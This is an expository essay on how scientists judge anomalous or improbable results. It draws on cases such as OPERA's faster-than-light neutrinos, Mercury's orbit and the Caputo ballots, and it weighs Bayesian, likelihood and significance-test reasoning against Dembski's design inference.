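Many surprising results turn out not to be real effects, so scientists usually look for an error before they look for a cause. This can take a long time, as it did with OPERA, a detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy. OPERA recorded neutrinos, very light particles that pass easily through rock, sent from CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, 730 km away. On 23 September 2011, CERN's *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos* (2011) announced that more than 15,000 detections seemed to show neutrinos moving 20 parts per million faster than light. Light takes 2.4 thousandths of a second to make the journey, and the neutrinos seemed to arrive about 60 nanoseconds sooner, a figure the physicist Matt Strassler also gives.

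In 2011, the OPERA team reported that neutrinos appeared to travel faster than light. If the measurement was right, something was wrong with Einstein's theory of relativity. The team had searched for a fault for months without finding one. Its spokesperson, Antonio Ereditato, said that the potential impact was "too large to draw immediate conclusions or attempt physics interpretations". The physicists reported the reading and asked others to check it, without offering a cause, natural or otherwise.

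The OPERA team also knew of evidence against faster-than-light neutrinos. In 1987 detectors on Earth had picked up neutrinos from an exploding star. Adam, Agafonova and colleagues (2011) point out in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* that the speed of those neutrinos matched the speed of light to within two parts in a billion, a margin 10,000 times smaller than the excess OPERA measured. The star's neutrinos had far less energy, so the two findings did not strictly contradict each other, but anyone who believed both had to explain why only high-energy neutrinos travelled faster than light.

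In November the team repeated the measurement with pulses only three nanoseconds long, to match each neutrino to the pulse that produced it. It recorded about 20 clean events, and the neutrinos still seemed too fast. In December the physicists began to recheck the timing system. They found that signals were taking 73.2 nanoseconds longer to travel through an 8.3 km optical fibre than in 2006 and 2007. By mid-February 2012 they had traced the delay to a badly connected cable, which reduced the light reaching the detector's master clock. They also found an oscillator that ran slightly fast, which had made the neutrinos seem slower.

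The team still had to show that the cable had been loose when it took the data, so physicists looked at muons, particles from cosmic rays, that had passed through both OPERA and a second detector about 160 metres away. The difference between the two detectors' times had jumped in about August 2008 and jumped back in December 2011, by an amount that matched the cable fault. After both corrections, Adam and colleagues found that the neutrinos arrived 6.5 nanoseconds early, with a statistical uncertainty of 7.4 nanoseconds and a systematic uncertainty of about 8, which is consistent with the speed of light. According to CERN, four experiments at Gran Sasso had produced the same result by June 2012.

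Physicists were right to suspect a fault before anyone had found one. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that one careful experiment in 100 has a hidden fault that would make neutrinos look faster than light, and that there is a one in 10,000 chance that they really are faster.

Among a million claims as unlikely as OPERA's, about 100 would be true, and about 10,000 of the others would look true because of a fault. A report like OPERA's would therefore be about 100 times more likely to come from a fault than from a real effect. If a second team tested these claims with separate equipment, only about 100 of the 10,000 false ones would still look true, alongside the 100 true ones, and the odds would be even. After a third team's tests, only one false claim would be left for every 100 true ones. This works only if the teams cannot share a fault, so it mattered that ICARUS, another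 Gran Sasso experiment, had its own timing system.

This reasoning does not depend on naturalism, since neutrinos that outran light would still be natural. But it works only for people who give the surprising effect some chance of being real. Someone who gave it no chance would blame a fault even after a thousand teams had found the same effect, and critics of evolution can fairly object to anyone who gives design no chance.

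Chance can also produce a false result when the equipment works properly. Physicists measure how far a result stands out from chance in units called sigma, and chance alone produces a four-sigma result about once in 32,000 tries. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026) quotes an earlier warning that particle physicists "should expect several" such flukes every year because together they inspect so many graphs. Even in a single graph with 100 separate points, the probability that at least one shows a one-in-100 fluctuation is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

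*Practical Statistics for Particle Physics* (2019) describes a recent case in which two detectors at CERN both recorded signs of a new particle at the same energy, one at 3.9 sigma and the other at 3.4. Theorists were quick to propose natural causes, as Larmer would expect, and wrote hundreds of papers to explain the signal. When more data came in, the signal vanished, and physicists gave up the particle despite these explanations.

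Because of such flukes, particle physicists usually wait for five sigma, about one chance in 3.5 million, before they claim a discovery. *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013) describes this threshold as a crude allowance for the number of places where people look. Lyons (2013), in *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma*, calls a single threshold "far too blunt a tool" and suggests different levels for different experiments. *Statistics for Searches at the LHC* (2013) favors a higher threshold for highly improbable effects, such as faster-than-light neutrinos. OPERA's first result passed the usual test, at about six sigma, but was wrong because of a loose cable. A high sigma makes a fluke unlikely but does not rule out equipment faults.

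Psychologists had a similar surprise in 2011, when Daryl Bem of Cornell University published nine experiments on precognition, the supposed ability to sense future events. In one, 100 students guessed which of two curtains on a screen hid a picture, and the computer chose the position only after the guess. When the picture was erotic, the students were right 53.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. A leading journal published the results even though Bem had no accepted theory to explain them.

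Believers and sceptics agreed on the design of the Transparent Psi Project before anyone collected data. Laboratories in several countries then repeated Bem's experiment, and the project reported its results in 2023. Over about 37,800 guesses, participants were right 49.89% of the time. With so many guesses, chance would typically move the figure by only about a quarter of a percentage point, so an effect as large as Bem's would have been obvious. Critics suspect that Bem's figures came from chance and from flexible choices about how to collect and analyse the data. Nobody has shown exactly what produced them, but scientists no longer need to find a cause for an effect that disappeared in a much larger and stricter trial.

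### When the result is real

When an anomaly survives every check, scientists must revise either the theory or another assumption behind the prediction. In the decades after 1821, Uranus drifted from the positions astronomers had calculated for it. By the mid-1840s the error was about two arcminutes, a fifteenth of the Moon's apparent width. Some astronomers wondered whether Newton's law of gravity failed so far from the Sun. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier supposed instead that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, and calculated where it should be. On 23 September 1846, Johann Galle in Berlin pointed a telescope there and found Neptune within one degree of the predicted place.

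Le Verrier protected a theory by proposing something nobody had ever seen, as critics accuse biologists of doing. But he said where to look, and astronomers could have found nothing there.

Le Verrier tried the same approach with Mercury. The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun moves slowly around the orbit, and in 1859 he reported that it moved faster than Newton's law allowed. Later astronomers put the excess at 43 arcseconds a century, which would take more than 4,000 years to add up to the width of the Moon in the sky. Le Verrier proposed one or more bodies inside Mercury's orbit. When a country doctor reported seeing a dark spot cross the Sun, Le Verrier accepted it as a new planet, which became known as Vulcan. Astronomers searched for it for half a century, especially during eclipses, but never confirmed a sighting.

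In 1894 Asaph Hall suggested changing the exponent in Newton's law of gravity from 2 to 2.00000016, which would give the right answer for Mercury, but later work on the Moon's motion ruled that out. In November 1915 Einstein calculated Mercury's extra motion from his new general theory of relativity and got 43 arcseconds, without adjusting anything to fit Mercury. The observations of Mercury had been correct, and Newton's theory was false.

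An anomaly can also come from a bad calculation. Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) recounts that for 60 years after Newton first tried to calculate the motion of the Moon's perigee, its closest point to the Earth, the predicted motion was only half of what astronomers observed. Europe's best mathematicians failed to remove the discrepancy, and a few people proposed changing the law of gravity. In 1750 Alexis Clairaut showed that the error was in the mathematics rather than the law.

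Something similar seems to have happened with the muon, which behaves like a tiny magnet. Physicists can calculate its magnetic strength from the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles. In 2021 researchers at Fermilab reported a measurement that, combined with an earlier one, differed from the prediction by 4.2 sigma, and many physicists hoped that unknown particles were responsible. The final measurement, announced in June 2025, agreed with the earlier ones and was precise to 127 parts per billion.

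The prediction had changed a few days before, when a large group of theorists published a new one. Their 2020 prediction was about 260 hundred-billionths below the measured value, with an uncertainty of about 45. The 2025 prediction was about 38 below it, with an uncertainty of about 63, so the discrepancy had gone. The theorists had earlier relied on collision experiments for the hardest part of the calculation. When newer experiments disagreed with older ones, they switched to supercomputer calculations from the theory itself. The disagreement between the experiments remained unexplained.

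### When do scientists give up a theory?

Kuhn's account of science helps the critics more than any of these cases does. He called a scientific field's shared theories, methods and model solutions its paradigm, and he argued that scientists never abandon a paradigm because of anomalies alone. He wrote that the decision to reject one is "always simultaneously the decision to accept another". In his view, someone who rejects the only available paradigm has stopped doing science, and colleagues will see that person as "the carpenter who blames his tools".

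According to Kuhn, every theory has anomalies, and scientists who stopped to examine each one would get little done. Most anomalies eventually go away, often through work done for another purpose. Kuhn found no general rule for when one becomes serious, but he gave examples. An anomaly may contradict a basic principle of the theory, resist experts for too long, or get in the way of something practical, as errors in astronomy did for the calendar in Copernicus's time. More and more researchers then work on the anomaly, and their conflicting adjustments to the theory lead to what Kuhn called a crisis, in which they no longer agree on what the theory is.

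If Kuhn is right, Johnson's complaint that biologists will not drop evolution until they have a better theory is accurate, but it applies equally to physicists and chemists. It also has little to do with methodological naturalism. Physicists kept Newton's theory of gravity, although it could not fully explain Mercury's orbit, because they had no better theory, and they replaced it once they did.

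Kuhn, however, was describing which theory scientists work with, and people can work with a theory they no longer believe. He quotes the physicist Wolfgang Pauli, who wrote, shortly before Werner Heisenberg found the way to a new quantum theory, that physics was "terribly confused" and that he wished he had been a film comedian. Scientists can also keep a theory while admitting that it doesn't explain everything. According to Kuhn, a crisis can end in three ways: scientists solve the problem with the old theory, replace that theory with a new one, or conclude that they cannot solve the problem with their current tools and leave it for a later generation.

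That last outcome contradicts the third premise as it stands. A weaker version, that scientists keep using their best theory until they find a better one, fits the history well. But it implies only that biologists would keep using evolution after a very improbable result. They might still doubt the theory, and they could still admit that it did not explain the result.

### How long can scientists say "not yet"?

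Critics may reply that "not yet" is a way of never giving up on natural explanations. Mind Matters' *Methodological Naturalism* (2025) says that ruling out supernatural causes from the outset is "dogma" if the data point to outcomes that natural causes cannot adequately explain. Someone could indeed answer every failure by promising a natural explanation later, and no evidence could refute that promise.

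How long a result has gone unexplained is a poor guide to whether it is reasonable to keep waiting for the existing theory to explain it. Astronomers puzzled over the Moon's perigee for about 60 years and Mercury's orbit for 56, yet Newton's theory turned out to be right about the Moon and wrong about Mercury.

What people have tried is a better guide to whether an explanation will be found than how long a result has gone unexplained. Suppose an astronomer gave Vulcan, the planet proposed to explain Mercury's orbit, a 50% chance of existing, and thought a good search would have a 90% chance of finding it if it did. After one failed search, the probability that Vulcan existed would fall to about 9%, and after a second independent failure to about 1%. By the early twentieth century, it was no longer reasonable to expect to find Vulcan. A failed search is much weaker evidence when nobody knows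 what to look for or few people have looked, which is part of the difficulty in searching for an explanation of life's origin.

Waiting for an explanation also becomes less reasonable when defenders keep changing a theory to fit the anomaly and the changes predict nothing else, a pattern the philosopher Imre Lakatos studied closely. It is very hard to defend once a rival theory gives the right answer without special adjustment, as Einstein's did.

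Scientists who say a result is "not yet" explained are predicting that it will be, and even a reasonable prediction could be wrong. A biologist may expect to find out how a puzzling organ evolved because biologists have succeeded with many similar organs. But until that happens, the organ's origin is not evidence for evolution, and if thorough searches keep failing where they ought to succeed, the biologist should become less confident.

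That loss of confidence should affect particular theories long before it affects natural causes in general. The failure to find Vulcan counted against the planet's existence and then against Newton's law, and the answer was another natural theory. Mind Matters' "cannot" is a stronger claim than any run of failures can support, since it covers explanations that nobody has yet proposed. Still, after enough failures, a provisional naturalist might look beyond natural causes, and someone who holds the intrinsic version would have to stop saying "not yet" and admit that science may never explain the result.

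## Does an improbable result count against a theory?

An extremely improbable result is not always a reason to doubt the theory that makes it improbable. Critics of evolution assume that such a result should make biologists doubt the theory, but the reasons this is mistaken apply to card games, roulette and physics as much as to biology.

### Modus tollens

If a theory implies that a result will not happen, and the result happens, then the theory is false. This form of argument, called modus tollens, is valid and doesn't require a rival theory. A single planet on a square orbit would refute Kepler's laws even if astronomers had nothing to replace them with.

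But many theories make some results improbable without forbidding them. Sober, in *Intelligent Design and Probability Reasoning*, argues that the following argument about such theories is invalid: if the theory is true, the result will very probably not happen; the result has happened; so the theory is very probably false. He thinks people trust it because some other valid arguments still work when "certainly" is weakened to "probably". For example, if rain would probably stop the match, and you learn that it is raining and nothing else relevant, you can conclude that the match will probably stop.

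Suppose you draw a card at random from what you take to be a normal pack and get the seven of hearts. The probability of drawing that card from a normal pack is only one in 52, but you should not conclude that the pack is probably abnormal. Every other card was just as improbable, so the same reasoning would lead you to that conclusion whichever card you drew.

Sober's next example involves a result far less probable than one in 52. On a roulette wheel with 38 pockets, the ball should land on double zero an average of once in 38 spins. If you spin the wheel 3,800 times and get 100 double zeros, exactly the expected number, the wheel is behaving just as it should. Yet the probability of that exact sequence of results is (1/38)¹⁰⁰ × (37/38)³⁷⁰⁰, or less than one in 10²⁰⁰ (a 1 followed by 200 zeros).

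The same thing happens to theories whose predictions are all nearly certain. If a theory makes 1,000 independent predictions, each with a 99% chance of coming true, the chance that all of them come true is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. If they all did, someone using the weaker argument would reject the theory because of its perfect record. As scientists collect more results, the whole collection becomes less probable on any theory that makes probabilistic predictions, including the true one.

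Sober argues that we should judge a theory by all the evidence we have, and a looser description of the roulette result leaves some out. A fair wheel has about a 96% chance of producing between 80 and 120 double zeros, so the result is probable if we describe it that way. But this description omits the order of the spins. If the 100 double zeros had all come in the first 100 spins, the total would have been the same, but we would have had strong reason to think the wheel was unfair.

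Sober thinks even the biologist Richard Dawkins made this mistake when he proposed a limit on how much luck a theory of the origin of life may assume.

### Fisher's disjunction

The statistician Ronald Fisher wrote, more carefully, that when a theory makes what we have observed very improbable, either an exceptionally rare chance event has occurred or the theory is false. Sober accepts this, which follows from what "very improbable" means. But we can't infer from it which of the two has happened, and Sober denies that it even gives us evidence against the theory.

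Titelbaum (2022), in *The Problem of the Priors and Alternatives to Bayesianism*, discusses the principle that we should treat sufficiently improbable events as practically impossible, which goes back to the nineteenth-century mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot. If we can ignore rare chance events, a result that is improbable under a theory must mean that the theory is false. Titelbaum rejects this reasoning with an example from the philosophers Dickson and Baird. Most soccer players are not goalkeepers, so if John plays soccer, he probably does not keep goal. If you then see John keeping goal in a soccer match, Cournot's principle implies that he does not play soccer, even though you have just watched him play.

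Titelbaum adds that we sometimes know in advance that something improbable has happened, because every available hypothesis makes the result improbable. It would then be odd to reject one hypothesis for making the result improbable, since the others do too.

### Bayes's theorem

To get from an improbable result to an improbable theory, we need more information, and Bayes's theorem specifies what it is. Let H be a hypothesis and O an observation. P(O | H) is the probability that O would occur if H were true, which statisticians call the likelihood of H. P(H | O) is the probability that H is true, given that O has occurred. People often confuse the two, although they can be very different. P(H) is the prior probability of H, before anyone takes O into account. The theorem is:

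P(H | O) = P(O | H) × P(H) / P(O)

In words, to find how probable a hypothesis is after an observation, multiply its likelihood by its prior probability, then divide by the overall probability of the observation. That overall probability covers both the case in which H is true and the case in which it is false:

P(O) = P(O | H) × P(H) + P(O | not-H) × P(not-H)

In Bayes' theorem, the probability of a hypothesis given an observation is P(O|H) × P(H) / P(O). A low likelihood, P(O|H), makes the numerator small, but the denominator may be small too, and the two can cancel out. In *Critical Notice*, a review of Sober's 2008 book *Evidence and Evolution*, Brigandt points out that even when the likelihood is tiny, the final probability of the hypothesis can have any value, depending on its prior probability, P(H), and the overall probability of the observation, P(O).

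Sober shows that the weaker form of modus tollens becomes valid if we add the premise that H was no more probable beforehand than O. P(H) divided by P(O) is then at most 1, so P(H | O) cannot be greater than P(O | H), which is tiny. This premise fails in the card example, because you were nearly certain that the pack was normal but gave the seven of hearts a chance of only about one in 52. The premise is stronger than necessary, as an example below will show, but any valid argument that the theory is probably false requires some estimate of how probable the observation would be if the theory were false.

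The theorem is easier to use when we compare two hypotheses, because P(O) then drops out:

P(H₁ | O) / P(H₂ | O) = [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] × [P(O | H₁) / P(O | H₂)]

The odds after the observation are the odds before it multiplied by the ratio of the likelihoods. In one of Titelbaum's examples, a positive medical test multiplies the odds that a patient has a disease by nine. If the odds were even before the test, the patient now has a 90% chance of being ill, but if only one such patient in 1,000 has the disease, the chance after a positive test is still below 1%.

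### The law of likelihood

Some philosophers and statisticians prefer not to use prior probabilities, because people disagree about them. They rely instead on the law of likelihood, which the philosopher Ian Hacking stated in 1965. It says that an observation O favours hypothesis H₁ over H₂ if and only if O is more probable under H₁, that is, if P(O | H₁) > P(O | H₂). The ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly O favours H₁. This holds even if both probabilities are tiny.

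Sober borrows an example from the statistician Richard Royall to show that an improbable observation can even support the hypothesis that made it improbable. You own two urns of coloured balls. In one, 2% of the balls are white, and in the other, 0.0001% (one in a million) are. Your valet fetches one of the urns, and you draw a ball from it at random. The ball is white. The chance of this was only one in 50 if he brought the 2% urn, but one in a million if he brought the other, so the draw favours the 2% urn by 20,000 to 1. If he was equally likely to bring either urn, the probability that he brought the 2% urn has risen from 50% to 99.995%.

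Suppose instead that half the balls in the other urn are white. The probability of drawing a white ball from the 2% urn is still one in 50, but the same draw now counts against that urn by 25 to 1. So you can't tell from that probability alone whether the draw counts for or against the 2% urn.

Tokhadze gives the example of two people who both carry a version of a gene that only one person in 10,000 has. If they are siblings, the probability of this is about one in 20,000, far below any usual threshold for rejecting a hypothesis. But the probability is one in 100 million if they are unrelated, so the shared gene is strong evidence that they are siblings.

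Under the law of likelihood, a result can strongly favour a hypothesis that remains improbable. Royall also considered drawing the ace of diamonds from a shuffled pack. The draw favours the hypothesis that all 52 cards are aces of diamonds over the hypothesis that the pack is normal, by 52 to 1. Many people find this absurd, probably because they are thinking of how rare such packs are. If one pack in 10,000 contained only aces of diamonds, the draw would raise the probability that this was such a pack from 0.01% to about 0.5%.

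The philosopher Branden Fitelson, whom Titelbaum cites, gives a harder case for the law. Someone draws a card from a normal pack and tells you that it is a spade. This proves that the card is black, but under the law it favours the hypothesis that the card is the ace of spades over the hypothesis that it is black, because an ace of spades is certain to be a spade, while a black card has only a 50% chance of being one. Some defenders reply that the law applies only to hypotheses that cannot both be true. The philosopher Deborah Mayo (2014) raises a more practical objection in *BREAKING THE (Royall) LAW! (of likelihood) (C)*. She asks what anyone can do with the knowledge that one hypothesis has a lower likelihood than another, since this does not show whether there is evidence against either.

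Mayo's complaint is fair if one wants a verdict on a single theory, but Sober thinks it is a mistake to expect one unless the observation is impossible under the theory. He doesn't rely on the law of likelihood for every purpose, though. Brigandt quotes his remark "I am prepared to be a Bayesian on Monday, Wednesday, and Friday", with other methods for the remaining days. Sober uses prior probabilities when he can defend them and otherwise compares likelihoods.

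### What significance tests do

Sober's argument is awkward to reconcile with the fact that scientists routinely reject hypotheses because the data would be improbable if the hypotheses were true, often with no definite rival in mind. They do this with Fisher's significance tests, and the five-sigma rule in particle physics is a strict version of such a test.

Titelbaum imagines a teacher whose 16 pupils have an average IQ of 110. The population average is 100, with a standard deviation of 15. A statistician starts with the null hypothesis, which is that only chance is at work, and calculates how often a random group of 16 would average 110 or more. This probability, called the p-value, is less than 0.4%. A statistician who had decided beforehand to reject the null hypothesis whenever the p-value was under 1% would therefore reject it.

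The justification for the test is that someone who always follows the 1% rule will reject a true null hypothesis less than 1% of the time. This does not mean that a rejected hypothesis has a less than 1% chance of being true, and in 2016 the American Statistical Association warned researchers against reading p-values that way. That chance also depends on how probable the effect was to begin with, as with OPERA's neutrinos. Titelbaum calculates that if only 5% of the ideas scientists test are true, almost half of the ideas that pass a 5% test will be false.

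A significance test also requires choosing how to describe the data. Titelbaum gives this sequence of 20 coin tosses: HHHTHHHHHTHHHHTHHHHH. A fair coin produces 17 heads, as here, less than half a percent of the time, so a test based on the number of heads rejects the hypothesis that the coin is fair. But the longest run of heads is only five, and a fair coin produces a run at least that long about 25% of the time, so a test based on the longest run does not reject it. If the sequence were ten heads followed by ten tails, the test based on the longest run would reject the hypothesis and the test based on the number of heads would not.

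The number of heads seems the better test if you suspect that a coin favours heads, and the longest run might be better if you suspect that each toss affects the next. So researchers seem to have some rival in mind when they choose a test, even if they never write it down. This may be why significance tests usually work well enough without a stated rival.

Dembski disagrees in *Design by Elimination vs. Design by Comparison*. His method for inferring design builds on Fisher's approach, so he needs to be able to reject a chance hypothesis without comparing it to an alternative. He argues that if you tossed a coin you thought was fair and got a thousand heads in a row, you would reject the hypothesis of fair, independent tosses even if you hadn't thought of an alternative. In his view, you would start looking for alternatives because the result was so improbable.

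This is surely right as a description of how people think. But any particular jumbled sequence of a thousand heads and tails has the same probability as a thousand heads, about one in 10³⁰¹, and would not make anyone suspicious. Both Dembski and Sober therefore require more than improbability. Dembski argues that only outcomes that match a simple pattern should count. On Sober's approach, a thousand heads are alarming because we can easily imagine causes that would produce them, such as a coin with two heads, while no ordinary cause would favour one particular jumble.

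Dembski gives a cleverer example, in which somebody draws a ball from an urn that holds 999,999 white balls and one black one. If the ball is white, they toss a fair coin, and if it is black, they toss a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. You see only the tosses. After ten heads in a row, the probability that the coin is fair is still 99.96%, because the black ball was so unlikely to be drawn. After 10,000 heads, Bayes's theorem makes it practically certain that the coin was the biased one. Dembski calls this absurd, because even the biased coin had a chance of only about one in 10⁴⁵⁸ of landing heads every time. He says the only sensible conclusion is that nobody was tossing either coin at random.

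Dembski's conclusion is right, and a Bayesian can reach it too. The calculation went wrong because it gave no probability to anything except the two coins. Suppose you had assigned a probability of one in a trillion to someone having rigged the tosses to land heads every time. After 10,000 heads, rigging would be more than 10⁴⁵⁰ times as probable as the biased coin. Dembski complains that Bayesians invent such alternatives only after the improbable result has alarmed them. They often do, but an explanation thought of late can still be a good one, and a prudent person would have reserved some probability from the start for explanations they hadn't thought of.

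### A theory against an unknown mechanism

We can leave room for surprises in science in the same way. If a theory that nearly everyone accepts has a prior probability of 0.99, we can give the remaining 0.01 to the hypothesis that some natural mechanism nobody has thought of is responsible. A result might then be improbable on both hypotheses, with a probability of one in 100 million on the accepted theory and one in 1,000 on the unknown mechanism.

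Before the result, the odds were 99 to 1 in favour of the accepted theory. The result was 100,000 times as probable under the unknown mechanism as under the theory. Dividing this likelihood ratio by 99 gives odds of about 1,000 to 1 in favour of the unknown mechanism. The probability of the accepted theory has therefore fallen from 99% to about 0.1%.

(The prior probability of the theory, 0.99, was much greater than the overall probability of the result, about one in 100,000, so Sober's extra premise was false here. The theory became improbable anyway.)

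This calculation included no supernatural hypothesis. Adding one would not have changed the odds between the two natural hypotheses, which depend only on those hypotheses' priors and likelihoods. A scientist who strictly follows methodological naturalism can therefore become almost certain that an accepted theory is false without having a replacement. To protect the theory from every improbable result, the scientist would have to assign unknown natural mechanisms a probability of zero, which methodological naturalism does not require. Doing so would be strange, given how often scientists have found natural causes that nobody had imagined.

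The outcome does depend heavily on how probable the unknown mechanism makes the result. This table keeps everything else the same:

| Probability of the result on the unknown mechanism | Probability of the accepted theory afterwards |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 1 million | 50% |
| 1 in 100 million | 99% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 99.99% |

In the last row, the same improbable result slightly strengthens the case for the accepted theory, as the white ball did for the 2% urn.

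### How probable is anything on "something else"?

The source of the one in 1,000 figure is open to question. Sober holds that we can compare two hypotheses only if each gives the observation a probability, and "some unknown mechanism" does not seem to give it one. There are many possible mindless processes, and he says we do not know what they would probably fail to produce. Titelbaum makes the same point about physics. General relativity yields definite predictions, but it is hard to see what to predict from the bare claim that it is false.

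Philosophers call such a claim the catch-all hypothesis. Rowbottom, in *Extending the Argument from Unconceived Alternatives*, quotes Wesley Salmon, who thought the question of its likelihood was "utterly intractable" because answering it would mean predicting the future history of science. Salmon proposed comparing only the theories people have already thought of. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic*, likelihoodists rely only on completely objective likelihoods, so they have a further reason to leave out the catch-all.

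The statistician George Barnard raised the problem in a discussion published in 1962, part of which appears in *G.A. Barnard* (2017). He said that probabilities must add up to one, so anyone who assigns them to hypotheses should be able to list every hypothesis that might explain the data. Leonard Savage, a leading Bayesian, replied that people can always complete the list by adding "something else". *G.A. Barnard* (2014) reprints the passage in which Savage admitted that the probability of the data given "something else" is likely to be "particularly vague", and called this "an unpleasant reality". But he thought the probability was still meaningful.

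Doctors, for example, can list the known diseases that might cause a patient's symptoms and keep some probability for a disease that nobody has identified. When researchers identify a new disease, it moves from this catch-all to the list, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic* describes. A doctor who gave no probability to unknown diseases could never conclude that a patient had one, however badly the known diseases fitted the symptoms.

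Bayesians can also manage with a rough estimate. In the example above, the accepted theory remains more probable unless the unknown mechanism gives the result a probability above about one in a million. Bayesians don't have to defend the exact figure of one in 1,000. They only need some reason to think the true figure is well above or well below one in a million. Fitelson and Thomason (2008), in *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore*, argue that implausible alternatives can matter too much to leave out, and here an alternative with a prior of only 1% decided the outcome.

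Such reasons exist only in some cases. An engineer who finds a bridge vibrating strangely knows a good deal about what unknown faults in bridges tend to do. Somebody faced with a process unlike any other may have no idea whether an unknown mechanism would make the result probable or even rarer. They can then give only a wide range of probabilities, and if that range runs from the top of the table to the bottom, they can't use the result to judge the theory. The result can still be a good reason to look for a mechanism, because people could work out how probable a specific mechanism would make it. Rowbottom notes that one newly conceived rival can sharply lower the standing of a theory that had looked well confirmed.

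If Sober is right that the catch-all has no usable likelihood, critics of evolution can fairly say that a theory with no stated rival could survive any result it merely made improbable. But this would be true of any theory in any field, and dropping methodological naturalism would change it only if somebody proposed a supernatural rival that gave the result a definite probability. Having no rival would also not support the theory, and a result that the theory ruled out would still refute it.

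The possibility of an unknown mechanism is a problem for critics of evolution too. Michael Behe argued that evolution cannot explain certain structures in cells. He dismissed the idea that an "as-yet-undiscovered natural process" might explain them, calling it a "phantom process" because nobody has any idea how it would work. Sober replied that ignorance is no reason to reject natural processes that we have not yet considered. This is DiMichele's worry about choosing among a, b and c when the answer is d. Ruhmkorff raises it in *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* against any argument that eliminates the known theories until one remains. Biologists who defend evolution only because its known rivals have failed risk the same mistake.

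## Can design be inferred by ruling out chance?

If people could infer a designer just by eliminating every other explanation, critics of evolution would not have to say what the designer wanted or was able to do. They would only have to find a sufficiently improbable feature of living things. William Dembski proposed a method of this kind in *The Design Inference* (1998). As he summarizes it in *Specified Complexity Made Simple*, the book claims that an event is a reliable sign of intelligence if it is very improbable and also fits the right sort of pattern.

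### The explanatory filter

Dembski calls his procedure the explanatory filter. It allows three explanations of any event, which he defines so that exactly one of them is correct. Fitelson, Stephens and Sober (1999), in *How Not to Detect Design*, summarise the steps roughly as follows:

1. If the event has a high probability, attribute it to regularity, meaning a law of nature or something close to one, and stop.
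2. Otherwise, consider chance. Reject it if it gives the event a low enough probability and the event fits a specification. If not, accept chance and stop.
3. If you have rejected both regularity and chance, accept design.

Design has no test of its own. You accept it because the alternatives have failed, without asking what a designer would probably have done.

A specification is a pattern that you can describe independently of the event that shows it. An arrow in the middle of a target suggests good aim only if nobody painted the target around the arrow. *The Design Inference* (1998) turns this idea into three formal conditions. The event must fit the pattern, you must be able to work out the pattern from background knowledge, and that knowledge must not change the probability of the event, assuming that chance produced it.

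To decide how improbable an event must be before we reject chance, Dembski counts the opportunities for it to happen. Ten heads in a row has a probability of about one in 1,000, which is surprising if you toss a coin only ten times, but not if you repeat the ten tosses thousands of times. Dembski calls the number of repetitions replicational resources. Ten tails would have been as suspicious as ten heads, so he also counts the patterns that would have aroused suspicion, which he calls specificational resources. Together they make up the probabilistic resources. He says we should reject chance if the probability of the event, given all these opportunities, is still below one half.

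He also calculates a limit for the whole universe. He allows for 10⁸⁰ particles, each able to change 10⁴⁵ times a second, over 10²⁵ seconds, which is more than 20 million times the present age of the universe. He takes the product, 10¹⁵⁰, as the largest number of events that anyone could ever specify, because nobody can specify anything without some particle changing. The one-half rule then gives a threshold of one in 2 × 10¹⁵⁰, and a run of 500 heads is just improbable enough to fall below it.

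### The Caputo ballots

Dembski's best-known example is Nicholas Caputo, a Democratic official in New Jersey. Caputo's job was to decide which party came first on the ballot, a position that wins some extra votes. He put the Democrats first in 40 of 41 elections. He said he had drawn the order from an urn that gave both parties the same chance.

Following Dembski's method, we first consider whether Caputo might honestly have used a lopsided device, such as a roulette wheel on which only double zero meant "Republican". Dembski rejects this because of what we know about the case. We then calculate the probability that fair draws would produce a result at least this favourable to the Democrats. We use this range of results because any exact sequence of 41 fair draws, including one that nobody would find suspicious, has a probability of one in 2.2 trillion. One sequence has 41 Democrats and 41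 sequences have 40, so the total probability is 42 times that, or about one in 52 billion.

This probability is far greater than one in 10¹⁵⁰, but we can still reject chance because very few officials have had such a job. About 36 billion of them would each have to make 41 fair draws for a result like this to be as likely as not. We therefore infer design, which in this case means cheating.

Fitelson and colleagues reach the same conclusion with the law of likelihood, by comparing how probable the result is if Caputo cheated and if he did not. They give no figure for cheating, but if a cheat would put the Democrats first 95% of the time, the probability of the exact sequence is 0.95⁴⁰ × 0.05, or about one in 156. The record then favours cheating over fair draws by about 14 billion to 1. With a figure of 80%, the ratio is still about 58 million to 1. Even if only one official in a million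 cheats, the 95% figure gives odds of about 14,000 to 1 that Caputo did.

The honest roulette wheel would produce the sequence with a probability of about one in 110, which is slightly higher than the probability under the 95% cheat. So we cannot exclude the wheel by comparing likelihoods. We have to rely, as Dembski does, on knowing that officials don't usually make decisions by spinning a roulette wheel.

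Fitelson and colleagues also wrote that the judges found against Caputo. Dembski corrected them in Metanexus' *Another Way to Detect Design?*, citing a *New York Times* report from July 1985. The New Jersey Supreme Court suggested changes to how Caputo held the drawings, to protect public confidence, but did not conclude that he had cheated. Dembski saw this as a warning about likelihoods, which he thinks are imprecise enough to cause miscarriages of justice. But Dembski's own method would also have led to the conclusion that Caputo cheated.

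### Problems with the filter

The two methods agree about Caputo, but Fitelson and colleagues argue that the filter gives wrong answers in other cases. To decide whether an event is due to a regularity, Dembski asks whether the event is common, not whether a law predicts it. A comet's return is rare, so anyone using the filter would have to deny that it was due to a regularity, even though Newton's laws predict it precisely.

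To rule out chance, we have to reject every possible chance hypothesis, including those nobody has thought of, and testing all the known ones cannot do that. Dembski says that we need to know which probability distributions were operating before we use his explanatory filter. Fitelson and colleagues reply that this requirement would stop people from making perfectly good design inferences. William Paley argued in 1802 that anyone who found a watch on a heath would infer a watchmaker, and he was right about the watch even though he had not surveyed every random process that might produce one.

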